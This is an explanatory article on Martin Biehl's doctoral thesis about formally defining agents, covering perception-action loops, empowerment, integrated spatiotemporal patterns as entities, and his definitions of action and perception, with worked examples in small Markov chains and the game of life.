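# Martin Biehl's doctoral thesis on the formal definition of agents

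## The question and the models Biehl started from

Martin Biehl completed his doctoral thesis, *Formal Approaches to a Definition of Agents*, in 2017 at the University of Hertfordshire, under the supervision of Daniel Polani. The copy on the preprint server arXiv went online in April 2017, although its title page is dated 2018. The thesis belongs to artificial life, the study of living things through simulations and other artificial systems with life-like behaviour. An agent, roughly, is something that does things, such as an animal, a bacterium or perhaps a robot. Biehl wanted to define agents mathematically, and he formally defined entities, actions and perceptions, but not goals.

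Biehl starts from a puzzle about action. If laws fix everything that happens in a world, or at least the odds of everything, they do the same for an animal's movements, and it is unclear what is left for the animal to do. Philosophers commonly separate actions from other events by saying that an individual makes its actions happen, while other events merely happen to it. Biehl takes up this distinction but concedes that it fails in a closed, lawful system, because nothing inside such a system can bring about anything beyond what the laws already bring about.

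Randomness does not solve the problem, because a strictly random event is independent of everything else, including the supposed agent, so there is no reason to attribute it to the agent. Biehl did not want random events to count as actions.

According to Biehl, people speak of actions when they cannot see or cannot follow the underlying mechanism. People once thought lightning was the act of an angry god, and stopped when physics explained it. Brains are the most complex objects known, and they are hidden inside skulls. Biehl suspects that an observer who could keep track of every part of a brain would see something no more special than an apple falling from a tree. Whether something counts as an action would then depend on the observer's ignorance, and Biehl looked for a definition that does not depend on the choice of observer.

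### The working definition

Biehl accepted the everyday concept of an agent. Barandiaran and colleagues had argued in 2009 that researchers broadly agree that an agent is at least a system that does something by itself, in some environment, according to goals or norms. Biehl reworded this to say that an agent is an entity that is inside a strictly larger system and has perception, action and goal-directedness. "Strictly larger" means that something other than the entity exists at every moment of the entity's existence. "Entity" is a broader term than "agent", since a soap bubble or a hurricane may be an entity without being an agent.

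As Biehl points out, this definition is weak because it allows any goal, whereas some authors require an agent's goals to serve its own interests, such as its survival. Biehl counts all living organisms as agents, including bacteria, but adds that the arguments would still work for a reader who grants agency only to humans.

The thesis does not define goal-directedness mathematically. Biehl kept action separate from purpose, though many philosophers consider purpose part of what an action is, so an entity can act in the thesis's sense without having a goal. The formal part therefore describes entities that perceive and act but need not be agents.

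To illustrate how a definition of agents could be tested, Biehl imagined a mathematical model of a beaker of chemicals. A good definition would predict the conditions under which a bacterium emerges in the beaker. Biehl thought such a test unlikely in the near future, and called the thesis's own definitions tentative.

### A universe made of random variables

Biehl had to choose a larger system before he could define an entity inside it. His choice is based on a few ideas from probability theory.

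A random variable is a quantity that takes one of several values with certain probabilities, like the result of a die roll. A Bayesian network is a set of random variables with arrows between them that never form a closed circle. Each variable's probabilities depend only on the variables that point to it, which mathematicians call its parents. To find the probability of a complete set of values, one multiplies together the probability of each value given the values of its parents:

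p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × p(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

A Markov chain is a Bayesian network in which the state at each time step depends only on the state one step before. Biehl's model universes are multivariate Markov chains, in which the state at each step consists of several variables. A trajectory is one complete history of such a universe, with a value for every variable at every time step.

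One of Biehl's own examples is a small universe with two variables, each either 0 or 1, over three time steps. A trajectory therefore consists of six values, which gives 2⁶ = 64 conceivable trajectories. But under this universe's law neither variable ever changes, so only four trajectories can occur, one for each starting state. The starting states are equally likely, so each of these trajectories has probability 1/4.

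A finite chain is a drastic simplification of real physics, which is continuous and quantum-mechanical. Biehl chose finite chains because they were the simplest class of systems that looked capable of containing an agent, and because every computer simulation is also finite. Biehl wrote that it was still undecided whether finite chains can contain agents.

The best-known system in this class is the game of life, which the mathematician John Conway introduced in 1970. It is a cellular automaton, a grid of black or white cells that all update together at every tick according to one rule. A black cell stays black if two or three of its eight neighbours are black, and a white cell turns black if exactly three are. Every other cell is white at the next tick. When the game is written as a Bayesian network, each cell at each time is a random variable whose parents are the same cell and its eight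 neighbours one tick earlier, and all the probabilities are 0 or 1.

Some patterns in this grid look like things. Biehl's standing example is the glider, a group of five black cells that changes shape from tick to tick and returns to its original shape after four ticks, one cell further along the diagonal. People naturally say that the glider moves, but the rule deals only with single cells and their neighbours and has no term for a glider or for motion. The glider puts the opening puzzle in a form simple enough to work on, in which a pattern seems to persist and travel even though the starting grid determines everything that happens.

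### The perception-action loop

Researchers who model agents mathematically usually avoid this difficulty by dividing the world in advance into an agent and an environment, which influence each other step by step. Biehl traces this perception-action loop to the biologist Jakob von Uexküll around 1920. Randall Beer gave it a modern form in 1995 using dynamical systems theory, and Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv wrote it as a Bayesian network in 2004.

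The simplest version of the loop has two variables at each time t: the agent's memory M and the environment E. The next state of each depends on the present states of both. This version has no explicit sensors or actions, but Biehl shows how to extract them from the transition probabilities.

Take the sensor values first. Two environment states e and e′ belong to the same sensor value if exchanging one for the other never changes the odds of what the agent's memory does next:

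p(next m | m, e) = p(next m | m, e′), for every present m and every next m

The environment states thus fall into groups, and each group is one sensor value. Differences between states in the same group don't affect the agent at this step. Actions are defined the same way in the other direction. Two memory states belong to the same action if they have the same effect on the environment's next state, whatever its present state is.

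Biehl's worked example has two memory states, m¹ and m², and three environment states, e¹, e² and e³. Hold the present memory state fixed. Let q, r and s be the probabilities that the next memory state is m¹ when the environment is in e¹, e² and e³. (The sample numbers in the table are only for illustration.)

| Relation | Sample values of q, r, s | Groups of environment states |
|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | {e¹, e², e³} |
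| q = r, s differs | 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 | {e¹, e²} and {e³} |
| All different | 0.9, 0.6, 0.2 | {e¹}, {e²} and {e³} |

In the first row, the environment makes no difference to the agent's next state, and Biehl says no perception occurs. In the second, the agent perceives something but cannot tell e¹ from e². In the third, it can tell all the environment states apart. One can also group environment states by their effect on the next two memory states instead of one. That can only split the groups further, because two states may have the same effect now and different effects later.

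Using these groups, one can draw a larger network in which the environment influences the agent only through a sensor variable S, and the agent influences the environment only through an action variable A. Biehl proves that adding S and A does not change the probability of any history of M and E.

Perception in this sense covers any influence from outside, and Biehl explicitly draws no line between perception, experience and sensory input. Even a stone warming in the sun would count as perceiving. The loop also puts few restrictions on what can count as an agent. Its mathematics is symmetrical, so one could swap the labels "agent" and "environment" without breaking any rule. Even two unrelated series of coin flips fit the network. Researchers have to add a further measure to the loop to say anything interesting about agents.

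### Empowerment

Polani's group at Hertfordshire had developed one such measure, in the language of information theory. The basic quantity there is entropy, the average uncertainty about a random variable in bits:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, a choice among four equally likely options has 2 bits, and a certain outcome has 0. Conditional entropy, H(X | Y), is the average uncertainty about X that remains after learning Y. Mutual information, I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y), is how much learning Y reduces uncertainty about X on average. It is 1 bit if Y is an exact copy of a fair coin flip X, and 0 if X and Y are independent.

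Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, proposed a general-purpose measure of how good a situation is for an agent, whatever the agent's task. They called it empowerment. It is the largest amount of information that an agent's actions can carry to its own later sensor readings. Engineers know this kind of maximum as the capacity of a communication channel. Here the sender is the agent's sequence of n actions, and the receiver is the agent's sensor n steps later:

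empowerment = max I(actions; later sensor reading)

The maximum is over all probability distributions on the possible action sequences. Suppose an agent can see a lamp and has one button that turns it on and another that turns it off. Its one-step empowerment is 1 bit. If each button does the opposite of what it should one time in ten, the figure drops to about 0.53 bits. If the agent can't sense anything, its empowerment is zero. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) later described empowerment as a measure of both an agent's control over its environment and its ability to sense that control.

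When each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes the agent can distinguish. Klyubin and colleagues placed an agent on an open grid where it could sense its own position and either step to any of the four adjacent cells or stay put. Five actions lead to five distinguishable outcomes, so one-step empowerment is log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. In the corner of a walled grid, two of the moves run into walls and leave the agent where it was, just as staying put does. That leaves three outcomes, so empowerment is log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits. In a maze that Klyubin and colleagues built, one-step values ranged from 1 bit to 2.32 bits.

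Adding a box to the grid showed how empowerment depends on what the agent can sense. In the open, the agent could reach 61 cells in five steps, which gave an empowerment of 5.93 bits. An immovable box blocked some paths and lowered empowerment nearby to as little as 5.86 bits. A box that the agent could both push and see raised it to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent could then change the box's final position as well as its own. When the agent could push the box but not see it, empowerment was 5.93 bits everywhere, as if there were no box.

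Empowerment, however, does not address the puzzle that opens the thesis. Computing it requires assuming that the agent can choose any sequence of actions, regardless of the state of the world. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv describe such an agent as having "free will" (their quotation marks) in a companion paper, *Empowerment*. This is a sensible way to measure what an agent could do, but in a closed system the laws also govern the agent's next action, and the calculation replaces that part of the laws with a free choice. It also requires specifying beforehand which variables are the agent's actuators and sensors.

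### What Biehl took over

Biehl takes the loop from this tradition. He models his definition of perception on the method of extracting sensor values, which he extends from a ready-made agent variable to patterns such as the glider. He does not claim that the method is original, and he expected that specialists already knew the proof that S and A capture every influence. Klyubin and colleagues use a closely related method in the empowerment papers, where they treat actions with the same effect on the sensor as a single "logical" action.

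Biehl also uses the loop to check his new definitions. He shows that, for the loop, the definition of perception gives the familiar sensor values and the definition of action agrees with non-heteronomy, an existing condition for autonomy. A definition that failed this test would have had no connection to two decades of results about agents.

Although Biehl belonged to Polani's group, empowerment appears in his thesis only in lists of earlier work on the loop. He never computes it for an entity or uses it to decide whether something is an agent. It could hardly have served that purpose, since it presupposes an agent with known sensors and actuators. The loop also presupposes an agent, because M is defined as the agent at every time and in every trajectory. Biehl judged this too restrictive for a general definition, so he first had to settle which parts of a Markov chain are candidates for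 being agents.

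## What counts as an entity: three conditions and a measure of integration

The thesis's account of entities grew out of a 2016 conference paper by Biehl, Ikegami and Polani, *Towards information based spatiotemporal patterns as a foundation for agent representation*. They imagined a computer model of the whole biosphere, accurate enough to contain counterparts of living organisms, and considered how to track a single bacterium in it.

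If the model records every particle, we cannot track the bacterium by following the particles that make it up now. A bacterium constantly takes in some molecules and expels others, so a list of those particles would soon include debris floating nearby and leave out much of the bacterium. If the model instead records the conditions at each point in space, following a fixed set of points fails as soon as the bacterium swims away. Comparing different possible histories raises a further difficulty. If the continents had been in slightly different places, the biosphere would presumably still have contained organisms, but in other locations and made of other particles.

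### Three conditions

In *Formal Approaches to a Definition of Agents*, Biehl turned these difficulties into conditions on any definition of an entity, using what he calls the non-preclusion argument. All agents are entities, so if at least one agent has a property, any definition that rules out that property for entities must be wrong. In Biehl's example, a single green agent would refute the claim that all entities are blue. The definition must allow entities to have the property, but need not require it of all of them.

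One condition is compositionality, meaning that an entity can have several parts, both in space and in time, as a glider does.

Another condition is degree of freedom traversal. A degree of freedom is one of the system's variables, such as one cell of the grid, and an entity traverses them if it occupies different ones at different times. After a few ticks a glider has left all its original cells, yet people still call it the same glider. This condition covers both the bacterium's metabolism and its swimming. Biehl concedes that one could get around it by relabelling the cells at every tick so that a moving glider always has the same labels. But no relabelling can do this for both a moving entity and a stationary one if they occupy the same cell at some point.

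The remaining condition is counterfactual variation, which means the entities in one trajectory can differ from those in another. They vary in extent if they occupy different cells, or if an entity is present in one trajectory and absent from the other. They vary in value if they occupy exactly the same cells but the cells have different colours. Biehl's example of variation in value is a pair of gliders at a single time step, each drawn with its border of white cells. Both cover the same cells, only two of which differ in colour.

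### Patterns instead of variables

Models such as the perception-action loop represent an agent by a set of random variables. Such a set can have many members, and it can contain different cells at different times, so it can satisfy compositionality and degree of freedom traversal. David Krakauer and colleagues used this flexibility in 2014 to search for biological individuals. But a set of variables cannot satisfy counterfactual variation in extent, because the same variables exist in every trajectory and only their values change. For example, if the game of life starts with an all-white grid, no glider ever appears, but any set of cells chosen to represent the glider still exists.

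Biehl therefore proposed that entities are spatiotemporal patterns. A spatiotemporal pattern fixes the values of some variables at some times and leaves the rest unspecified. It is a snippet of a trajectory and occurs in some trajectories but not in others.

Patterns are so specific that a glider shifted one cell to the left is a different pattern. They also cannot express general statements about several variables. Biehl, Ikegami and Polani (2017), in *Specific and Complete Local Integration of Patterns in Bayesian Networks*, give the example of two bits that are either both 0 or both 1. No single pattern covers exactly these two cases, because a pattern must either fix each bit's value or leave it open.

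Most patterns, such as half a glider together with half of some distant object, are not things in any ordinary sense. A definition of an entity therefore has to select some of the patterns, and Biehl calls the selected patterns an entity-set. His definitions of action and perception work for any entity-set, so a reader can accept them and still reject his choice of entities.

### How much the argument establishes

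The non-preclusion argument is about agents, but Biehl's main examples are not known to be agents. He says that the glider is not necessarily life-like. His other examples come from simulations, including reaction-diffusion spots, which are patches of simulated chemicals that hold together and can move. This hardly matters for compositionality and degree of freedom traversal, since real organisms consist of many molecules and replace them during their lives.

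Counterfactual variation is harder to support, because nobody can observe another history of the universe. Biehl grants this and gives the example of two identical aquariums that contain different fish. The laws of physics are the same in both, so each fish could presumably have been in the same place in the other aquarium. A single aquarium would then have possible histories with different fish in different places. The argument rests on plausibility and assumes that other starting conditions were possible. But anyone who models the world as a Markov chain already makes that assumption, and denying the conclusion would mean that an organism occupies the same variables however the world begins.

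The conditions are also very permissive, because the set of all patterns, including every arbitrary combination of cells, satisfies them. They rule out fixed sets of variables but do little to identify which patterns are entities. Biehl lists birth, death, growth and replication as further phenomena that a definition should allow, but leaves them for later work.

Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring had reached a similar view in 2012 from the theory of artificial intelligence. They rejected an assumption in Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition of intelligence, that an agent has its own memory which the environment cannot overwrite. They argued that in the most realistic case, a single memory holds the data of both agent and environment. The boundary between the two then disappears, and nobody can freely choose how the agent behaves, only the initial state of the whole system.

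Orseau and Ring suggested marking some "heart" pattern and measuring success by how long it survives. Biehl agreed about the single memory but objected to choosing the pattern from outside the system. He pointed out that if one may also choose the laws, preserving the heart is trivial, because one can choose laws under which nothing ever changes. He wanted the system's laws to determine which patterns count as entities.

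### Measuring integration

Biehl's criterion starts from the observation that parts of organisms are rarely found alone. The presence of an arm makes a human body much more likely, and a body makes an arm more likely, but an arm barely changes the probability that a rock is nearby. The same reasoning works over time, since the presence of an animal makes it more likely that an animal will be in the same area a moment later. It also applies to some lifeless things, such as soap bubbles. A whole bubble can last for minutes, but half a bubble lasts only a split second. Biehl and colleagues noted in the conference paper that rocks fit less well, because half a rock is still a rock.

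To make this exact, take a pattern x and cut it into parts x₁, …, xₖ. If the parts were independent, the probability of the whole would be the product of their probabilities. Specific local integration (SLI) compares the actual probability with this product:

SLI = log₂ [ p(x) / (p(x₁) × … × p(xₖ)) ]

SLI is positive if the parts occur together more often than they would if they were independent, zero if they occur together exactly that often, and negative if they occur together less often. For a given number of parts k, the largest possible value is −(k − 1) log₂ p(x), which a pattern reaches when none of its parts ever occurs without the whole. SLI is negative, for example, when a pattern often occurs with exactly one part missing.

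One pattern can have a different SLI for every way of cutting it up. Complete local integration (CLI) is the lowest of these values:

CLI = minimum of SLI over all ways of cutting x into two or more parts

Biehl proposes defining an entity as a pattern whose complete local integration (CLI) is above zero, and calls such a pattern an ι-entity (iota-entity). Because CLI is a minimum, a single division into independent parts is enough to disqualify a pattern, however strongly its other parts depend on each other.

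Checking only cuts into two parts can miss a failure. Suppose three cells are each black with probability 0.5, any two of them are both black with probability 0.22, and all three are black with probability 0.115. Separating any one cell from the other two gives a product of 0.5 × 0.22 = 0.11, which is below 0.115, so the all-black pattern passes every two-part cut. Separating all three gives 0.5³ = 0.125, which is above 0.115, so the pattern fails and is not an ι-entity.

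### A worked example

The small universe of two bits that never change, over three time steps, shows how the measure works. One can draw a trajectory as a grid with two rows, one for each bit, and three columns, one for each time step. (The thesis and the 2017 article print the starting probability of each bit's value as 1/4. It must be 1/2, since both values are equally likely.)

For example, a row whose three cells are all 0 has probability 1/2, because the first cell determines the other two. Any part of the row also has probability 1/2. Cutting it into two parts gives log₂ [(1/2) / (1/2 × 1/2)] = 1 bit, and cutting it into three gives 2 bits. The minimum is 1 bit, so the row is an ι-entity.

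| Pattern | Probability | Product for the weakest cut | CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two cells of one row | 1/2 | 1/2 × 1/2 | 1 bit |
| All three cells of one row | 1/2 | 1/2 × 1/2 | 1 bit |
| One cell from each row | 1/4 | 1/2 × 1/2 | 0 |
| The whole trajectory | 1/4 | 1/2 × 1/2 | 0 |

The whole trajectory is not an ι-entity because it can be divided into two independent rows. Each row contains one three-cell pattern and three two-cell patterns, all of them ι-entities, so every trajectory has eight. Biehl expected the complete rows to be entities but was less prepared to find shorter ones within them. Two of the eight contain only the first and last cells of a row, so they disappear at the middle step and then return, which is odd for a definition that should explain how things persist.

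Biehl sums up the criterion by saying that every part of an entity makes every other part more probable. Taken literally, this requires more than the formula does, as an example from outside Biehl's work shows. Suppose three bits always have an even sum, and the four possible values, 000, 011, 101 and 110, each have probability 1/4. Any two of the bits are independent, so no single bit makes another more probable. Yet 000 is an ι-entity. Separating one bit from the other two gives (1/4) / (1/2 × 1/4) = 2, and separating all three gives (1/4) / (1/8) = 2, so the CLI is log₂ 2 = 1 bit, the same as for the constant row.

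The formula compares each part with everything else in the pattern, and here any two bits determine the third. One part can even make another less probable. If 000 and 110 each have probability 0.24, and 011 and 101 each have probability 0.26, a 0 in the first bit lowers the chance of a 0 in the second from 0.5 to 0.48, but the CLI of 000 is still 1 bit.

### The disintegration theorem

The main mathematical result about ι-entities, the disintegration theorem, concerns whole trajectories. A partition is a way of cutting a trajectory into parts, and each partition has an SLI. Suppose we take all possible partitions of a trajectory and discard every one that could be cut more finely without raising its SLI. Then every part in the remaining partitions is either a single cell or an ι-entity, and every ι-entity in the trajectory appears in at least one of these partitions.

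In the example with two constant bits, only two partitions have the lowest SLI, which is 0. One leaves the trajectory whole, and the other splits it into its two complete rows. Only the second remains, because it is finer.

The proof is short. If some part were not an ι-entity, one could cut it further without raising the SLI of the partition, so the procedure would already have discarded that partition. Conversely, if a partition keeps an ι-entity whole and cuts the rest of the trajectory into single cells, it can only be made finer by cutting the ι-entity itself, which raises the SLI.

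The theorem links two intuitive approaches, looking for patterns that hold together internally and looking for ways to divide a history into parts that are as independent as possible. Ideally, Biehl and colleagues wrote, ι-entities would also be the solution to a well-defined mathematical problem. They knew of no such problem, and said that without one the ι-entities might be an artefact of a misguided approach.

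### Other ways of picking out entities

Researchers already had methods for highlighting gliders in a cellular automaton, but most assess each time step separately. As a result, when two gliders collide and one emerges, they can't be used to tell whether it is one of the old gliders or a new one. CLI applies to patterns that extend over time, so in principle it could settle such cases, though Biehl and colleagues had not shown that it does.

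In 2014, Randall Beer took a different approach to identity over time. He sorted the updates of cells in the game of life into five types of process and mapped how these processes and the cells of a glider produce one another. If the same network of relations recurs later, the structure has what Beer calls organisational closure and counts as the same thing. This works well for the glider, but a glider that is briefly disturbed and then recovers would lose its identity. Beer considered accepting any kind of closure instead, but then a blinker, a row of three cells that flips back and forth, could turn into a glider and remain the same individual. CLI avoids this choice because it doesn't require anything to recur, but as a result the later stages of an ι-entity need not resemble the earlier ones at all.

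Biehl's proposal most closely resembles a method that David Balduzzi published in 2011. Balduzzi's method groups cells across space and time into larger units and looks for the grouping that best describes a given trajectory. These units depend on how they interact with other units, whereas CLI depends only on relations inside a pattern. The conference paper criticised the method for using the same grouping in every trajectory. The thesis instead says that the units do vary between trajectories, which would make the method a serious alternative.

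CLI also borrows from integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness developed by Giulio Tononi and colleagues. Integration in that theory is also measured by comparing every partition of a system and using the weakest one. However, the 2014 version evaluates a system's state at a single moment and does not identify which later state belongs to the same entity. One can add time by first grouping variables from different steps, but Biehl points out that a fixed grouping limits how much the extent of entities can vary between trajectories.

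### Noise, tests and cost

Biehl and colleagues also tried a noisy version of the two-bit universe. At each step, the pair of bits keeps its joint state with probability 0.97 and jumps to each of the three other states with probability 0.01. All 64 trajectories can now occur, but the four constant ones still have a combined probability of 0.94.

On a constant trajectory, the eight original ι-entities remain. Two neighbouring cells in a row now have a joint probability of 0.49, which gives a CLI of log₂ (0.49 / 0.25) = 0.971 bits. New ι-entities that span both rows also appear, because one jump can flip both bits at once and the rows are no longer independent. Their CLI values are much lower, down to about 0.014 bits, but any positive CLI is enough, so they count as entities just as the rows do. The noisy universe also contains ι-entities that change rows and ι-entities that differ between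 trajectories, so the definition allows what the three conditions require.

Tests on the game of life have been much cruder. For the conference paper, Biehl and colleagues used a 4 by 4 grid whose opposite edges join up, and they calculated SLI only for the partition into single cells. A positive value for that partition is necessary but not sufficient for a pattern to be an ι-entity. Over three time steps, an entirely white grid scored 4.9, while the highest-scoring history scored 85.4. In a history with a moving shape, the best pattern with 14 cells per step occupied different cells at each step and scored 54.4. When they moved the starting state down by one cell, the pattern on the original cells scored only 39.8, but the pattern that had moved with the starting state again scored 54.4. The two scores of 54.4 had to match because the rule is the same everywhere on the grid. Biehl and colleagues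 called the results inconclusive about whether the method can track anything relevant to agents.

Larger tests require enormous amounts of computation and memory. The six variables in the two-bit universe have 203 partitions, and the number of partitions grows faster than exponentially with the number of variables. A 7 by 7 game of life over three steps has 147 variables and therefore 2¹⁴⁷, or about 1.8 × 10⁴⁴, conceivable trajectories. Biehl and colleagues estimated that storing a probability for each would take around 10³⁰ petabytes. The rules allow only 2⁴⁹ of these trajectories, one for each starting grid, but a pattern that covers all 147 variables still has more than 10¹⁰⁰ partitions. They therefore could not check whether the glider is an ι-entity, and suggested that mathematical proofs were more promising than computation.

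## How an entity can act and perceive, and where the definitions ran into trouble

Biehl's first attempt to define actions, in *Apparent actions and apparent goal-directedness* (Biehl and Polani, 2015), relied on a passive observer who has a memory and receives a series of sensor readings. At two different moments, the observer may have the same reading and the same memory but receive different readings next. Nothing the observer knows explains the difference, so the observer suspects a hidden mechanism. Biehl and Polani call this an apparent action. They measure it as H(S′ | S, M), the average uncertainty about the next reading S′ given the present reading S and the memory M.

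They also proposed measuring apparent goal-directedness by how much a standard compression program such as gzip can shorten the record of readings. The idea is that pursuing a goal leaves patterns, which make data compressible.

| Example | Apparent actions | Apparent goal-directedness |
|---|---|---|
| A particle in random Brownian motion | Yes | Very low |
| A thrown ball, if the observer remembers the previous reading | None | High |
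| A thief trying combinations on a safe | Yes | Some, as the thief never repeats a combination |

An observer who saw only the ball's height would need memory to predict its motion, because the same height is followed once by a rise and once by a fall. Biehl and Polani required both unpredictability and compressibility for apparent agency, so of the examples only the thief qualifies. But the combination is easy to satisfy. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten would also qualify, because it is unpredictable and its record is compressible.

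In *Formal Approaches to a Definition of Agents*, Biehl kept the idea of a hidden mechanism but dropped the particular observer. The thesis compares the same moment in two possible histories, rather than two moments in one history as the 2015 paper does. An action requires everything outside the entity to be identical at that moment in both histories.

### The definition of action

Take an entity x that exists at times t and t + 1 in some trajectory. It performs an action at time t if there is an entity y, also present at both times, that meets four conditions:

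- y occurs in a different trajectory, which has a probability above zero.
- At time t, x and y occupy the same variables.
- At time t, everything outside x and y is the same in both trajectories.
- At time t + 1, x and y differ.

Biehl calls y a co-action entity and its state at t + 1 a co-action. The conditions are symmetric, so y also performs an action in its own trajectory.

The third condition replaces the observer, because any observer outside the entity is part of its environment, and the environment is in the same state in both trajectories. Even an observer who could once distinguish x from y must have forgotten the difference by time t. An action therefore still results from the laws, but nobody could tell from the environment at that moment which of the alternatives will happen.

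Biehl argues that alternative trajectories matter to anyone trying to model the world from inside it, even though nobody ever experiences a second one. Such a modeller lacks the data to tell which trajectory will occur and should be prepared for both.

Biehl distinguishes two ways in which two entities, x and y, can differ at t + 1. In a value action, they occupy the same variables with different values, which need not affect anything outside the entity. In an extent action, they occupy different variables, as when an animal could step either left or right. This always changes which variables belong to the entity and which to its environment.

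The definition is deliberately weak. In the universe of two bits that never change, a top row of 0s never changes, yet it performs a value action at every step because it could have been a row of 1s next to the same bottom row. The definition also doesn't require the entity's present state to influence its next one, and x and y may even be identical at time t. In a deterministic system, a value action must come from a difference inside the entity, since identical complete states have identical successors, but in a system with randomness, chance alone can produce one.

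### Actions and autonomy

Biehl checked the definition against the perception-action loop, where the entities are the complete histories of the agent's memory M. These histories all occupy the same variables, so only value actions are possible.

In 2008, Bertschinger and colleagues had proposed a measure of autonomy for agents in the loop. One component is non-heteronomy, which means that the environment does not determine the agent's next state. They measured it as the uncertainty about the next memory state that remains when one knows the present environment:

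H(Mₜ₊₁ | Eₜ) = −Σ p(e) Σ p(m | e) log₂ p(m | e)

Here e ranges over the present environment states and m over the next memory states. In the loop, actions occur at time t exactly when this quantity is above zero. If a history acts, there are two possible trajectories with the same environment state e and different next memory states m and m′. Both p(m | e) and p(m′ | e) are then above zero, so neither can be 1, and each adds a positive amount to the sum. If no history acts, each possible environment state allows only one next memory state and the sum is zero. With n possible next states, the entropy can be at most log₂ n, so the maximum non-heteronomy rises with the number of co-actions.

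An agent that copies the environment's present state scores 0 and never acts. A bit that never changes, and is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the environment, scores 1 bit. So does a memory that is set by a new coin flip at every step. Bertschinger and colleagues address the coin-flip case with another component of their measure, self-determination, which is the degree to which the agent's present state determines its next one.

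Biehl's definition of action doesn't itself exclude random events, but leaves that to the entity-set. The loop's entity-set doesn't exclude them either, since it contains every possible history of M. The ι-entities looked more promising. A pattern with an independent part, such as a coin flip, cannot be an ι-entity, so Biehl expected that random events would not be parts of entities.

The test is also limited to one past step, so earlier states of the environment could still determine what the agent does. Biehl notes that one can require the environments to match over several past steps.

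### The definition of perception

An entity is a fixed pattern that already contains the results of everything the environment did to it. Biehl calls these influences perception, and recovers them by comparing the entity with others that have the same past.

Biehl starts with all entities that are identical to x up to time t and still exist at t + 1, including x itself, and calls them co-perception entities. He then keeps only the environments at time t that can occur together with at least one of these entities, including that entity's entire future. He admits that a condition about the future looks strange from a causal point of view, but argues that in any other environment, no entity with this past will be there to perceive anything.

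The co-perception entities are then sorted into branches, so that two of them are in the same branch if they have the same state at t + 1. Differences that appear only later don't count. For each environment e, Biehl adds up the probabilities of the futures in each branch and divides by the total over all branches:

p(branch b | e, past) = (sum over futures in b) / (sum over futures in all branches)

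Biehl calls the resulting distribution the branch-morph. Environments with the same branch-morph form a group, and each group is one perception. The table shows how this works for an entity with two branches, using invented numbers.

| Environment | Branch a | Branch b | Neither | Branch-morph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e¹ | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.75, 0.25 |
| e² | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.75, 0.25 |
| e³ | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5, 0.5 |

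The entity can tell e³ from the other two but cannot tell e¹ from e², even though it is twice as likely to continue in e² as in e¹. Dividing by the total removes this difference, so the construction leaves out the environment's effect on whether the entity continues to exist.

The formula also requires the futures to be mutually exclusive. If two of them can occur together, adding their probabilities counts some trajectories twice. Biehl therefore introduced non-interpenetration, the condition that two entities that share a past but later differ can never occur in the same trajectory. He considered a stricter rule against any overlap between entities, but a cell and the body that contains it would violate that rule if both are entities.

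In the perception-action loop, different histories of the agent exclude each other, and one of them always occurs. The branches are then the possible next memory states, and the branch-morph is p(next m | m, e). Grouping environments by their branch-morph gives the loop's usual sensor values for the agent's present memory state.

### The glider's perceptions

Randall Beer had already analysed perception in the game of life in *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life* (2014). A system's "cognitive domain", a term from the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, is all the interactions it can undergo without losing its identity.

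Beer counts the white cells around the glider's black cells as part of the glider, which leaves 24 cells immediately outside it. Each can be black or white, so there are 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 possible environments. Beer tried all of them on each of the glider's two basic shapes, the wedge and the rocket, and checked whether a glider was still there one tick later. Of these environments, 16,683,428 destroy both shapes. The wedge survives 72,440 and the rocket 22,496, including 1,148 that both survive.

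Beer then grouped the survivable environments by the glider state that follows, which gives four classes for the wedge and two for the rocket. In one class for each shape, the glider carries on as it would in empty space. Environments in the other classes change its shape, orientation or direction of travel. Two environments in the same class have the same effect on the glider, even if they look different to us.

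Biehl thought his definition of perception generalised Beer's classes to systems with randomness. It groups environments by the probabilities of the next states they lead to. In a deterministic system, this is the same as grouping them by outcome, as Beer did, because each environment leads to only one next state. The two accounts differ more on action. For Maturana and Varela, any change through which a system preserves its identity can count as action, whereas Biehl also requires that an alternative was possible.

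### Overlapping entities

Biehl tried both definitions on the ι-entities of his two small universes. In the universe of constant bits, these entities act but do not perceive, as one would expect of bits that never influence each other.

The ι-entities violate non-interpenetration in both universes. For example, a complete row of 0s and its first two cells are both ι-entities. They occur in the same trajectory and have the same past, but the row continues after the two-cell pattern ends.

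Perception can still be defined by comparing an entity with selected alternatives that are mutually exclusive, but the result may depend on which alternatives are selected. Biehl's example uses the noisy universe, where staying put has probability 0.97 and each possible jump has probability 0.01. A dot marks a cell that the pattern does not specify.

| ι-entity | Top bit over time | Bottom bit over time |
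|---|---|---|
| x | · 0 0 | 1 · 1 |
| y | · 1 1 | 1 · 1 |
| z | · 1 1 | 1 1 1 |

All three have a 1 in the bottom cell at the first step, and their environment is the top cell. Both y and z exclude x, so either can serve as the alternative to x, but not both, because y occurs whenever z does.

If the top cell is 0 at the first step, the probability of x's future is 0.97 × 0.97 + 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.9410. For y it is 0.01 × 0.97 + 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0098, and for z it is 0.01 × 0.97 = 0.0097. Between x and y, x therefore has a probability of 0.9410 / 0.9508 = 4705/4754, or about 0.98969. Between x and z, it has a probability of 0.9410 / 0.9507 = 9410/9507, or about 0.98980.

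The difference is tiny, and the perceptions are the same. With either alternative, x can distinguish a top cell of 0 from a top cell of 1, where its probability is only about 0.01. Biehl attributed this agreement to the small size of the example. Perceptions depend on whether probabilities are exactly equal, so in a larger system a slight change in probability could merge or split the groups.

To fix this, Biehl suggested taking entities only from the partition with the lowest SLI in each trajectory. The parts of a partition never overlap, so he expected the resulting entity-set to satisfy non-interpenetration. He left this for future work, but applying the rule to the noisy universe reveals two difficulties.

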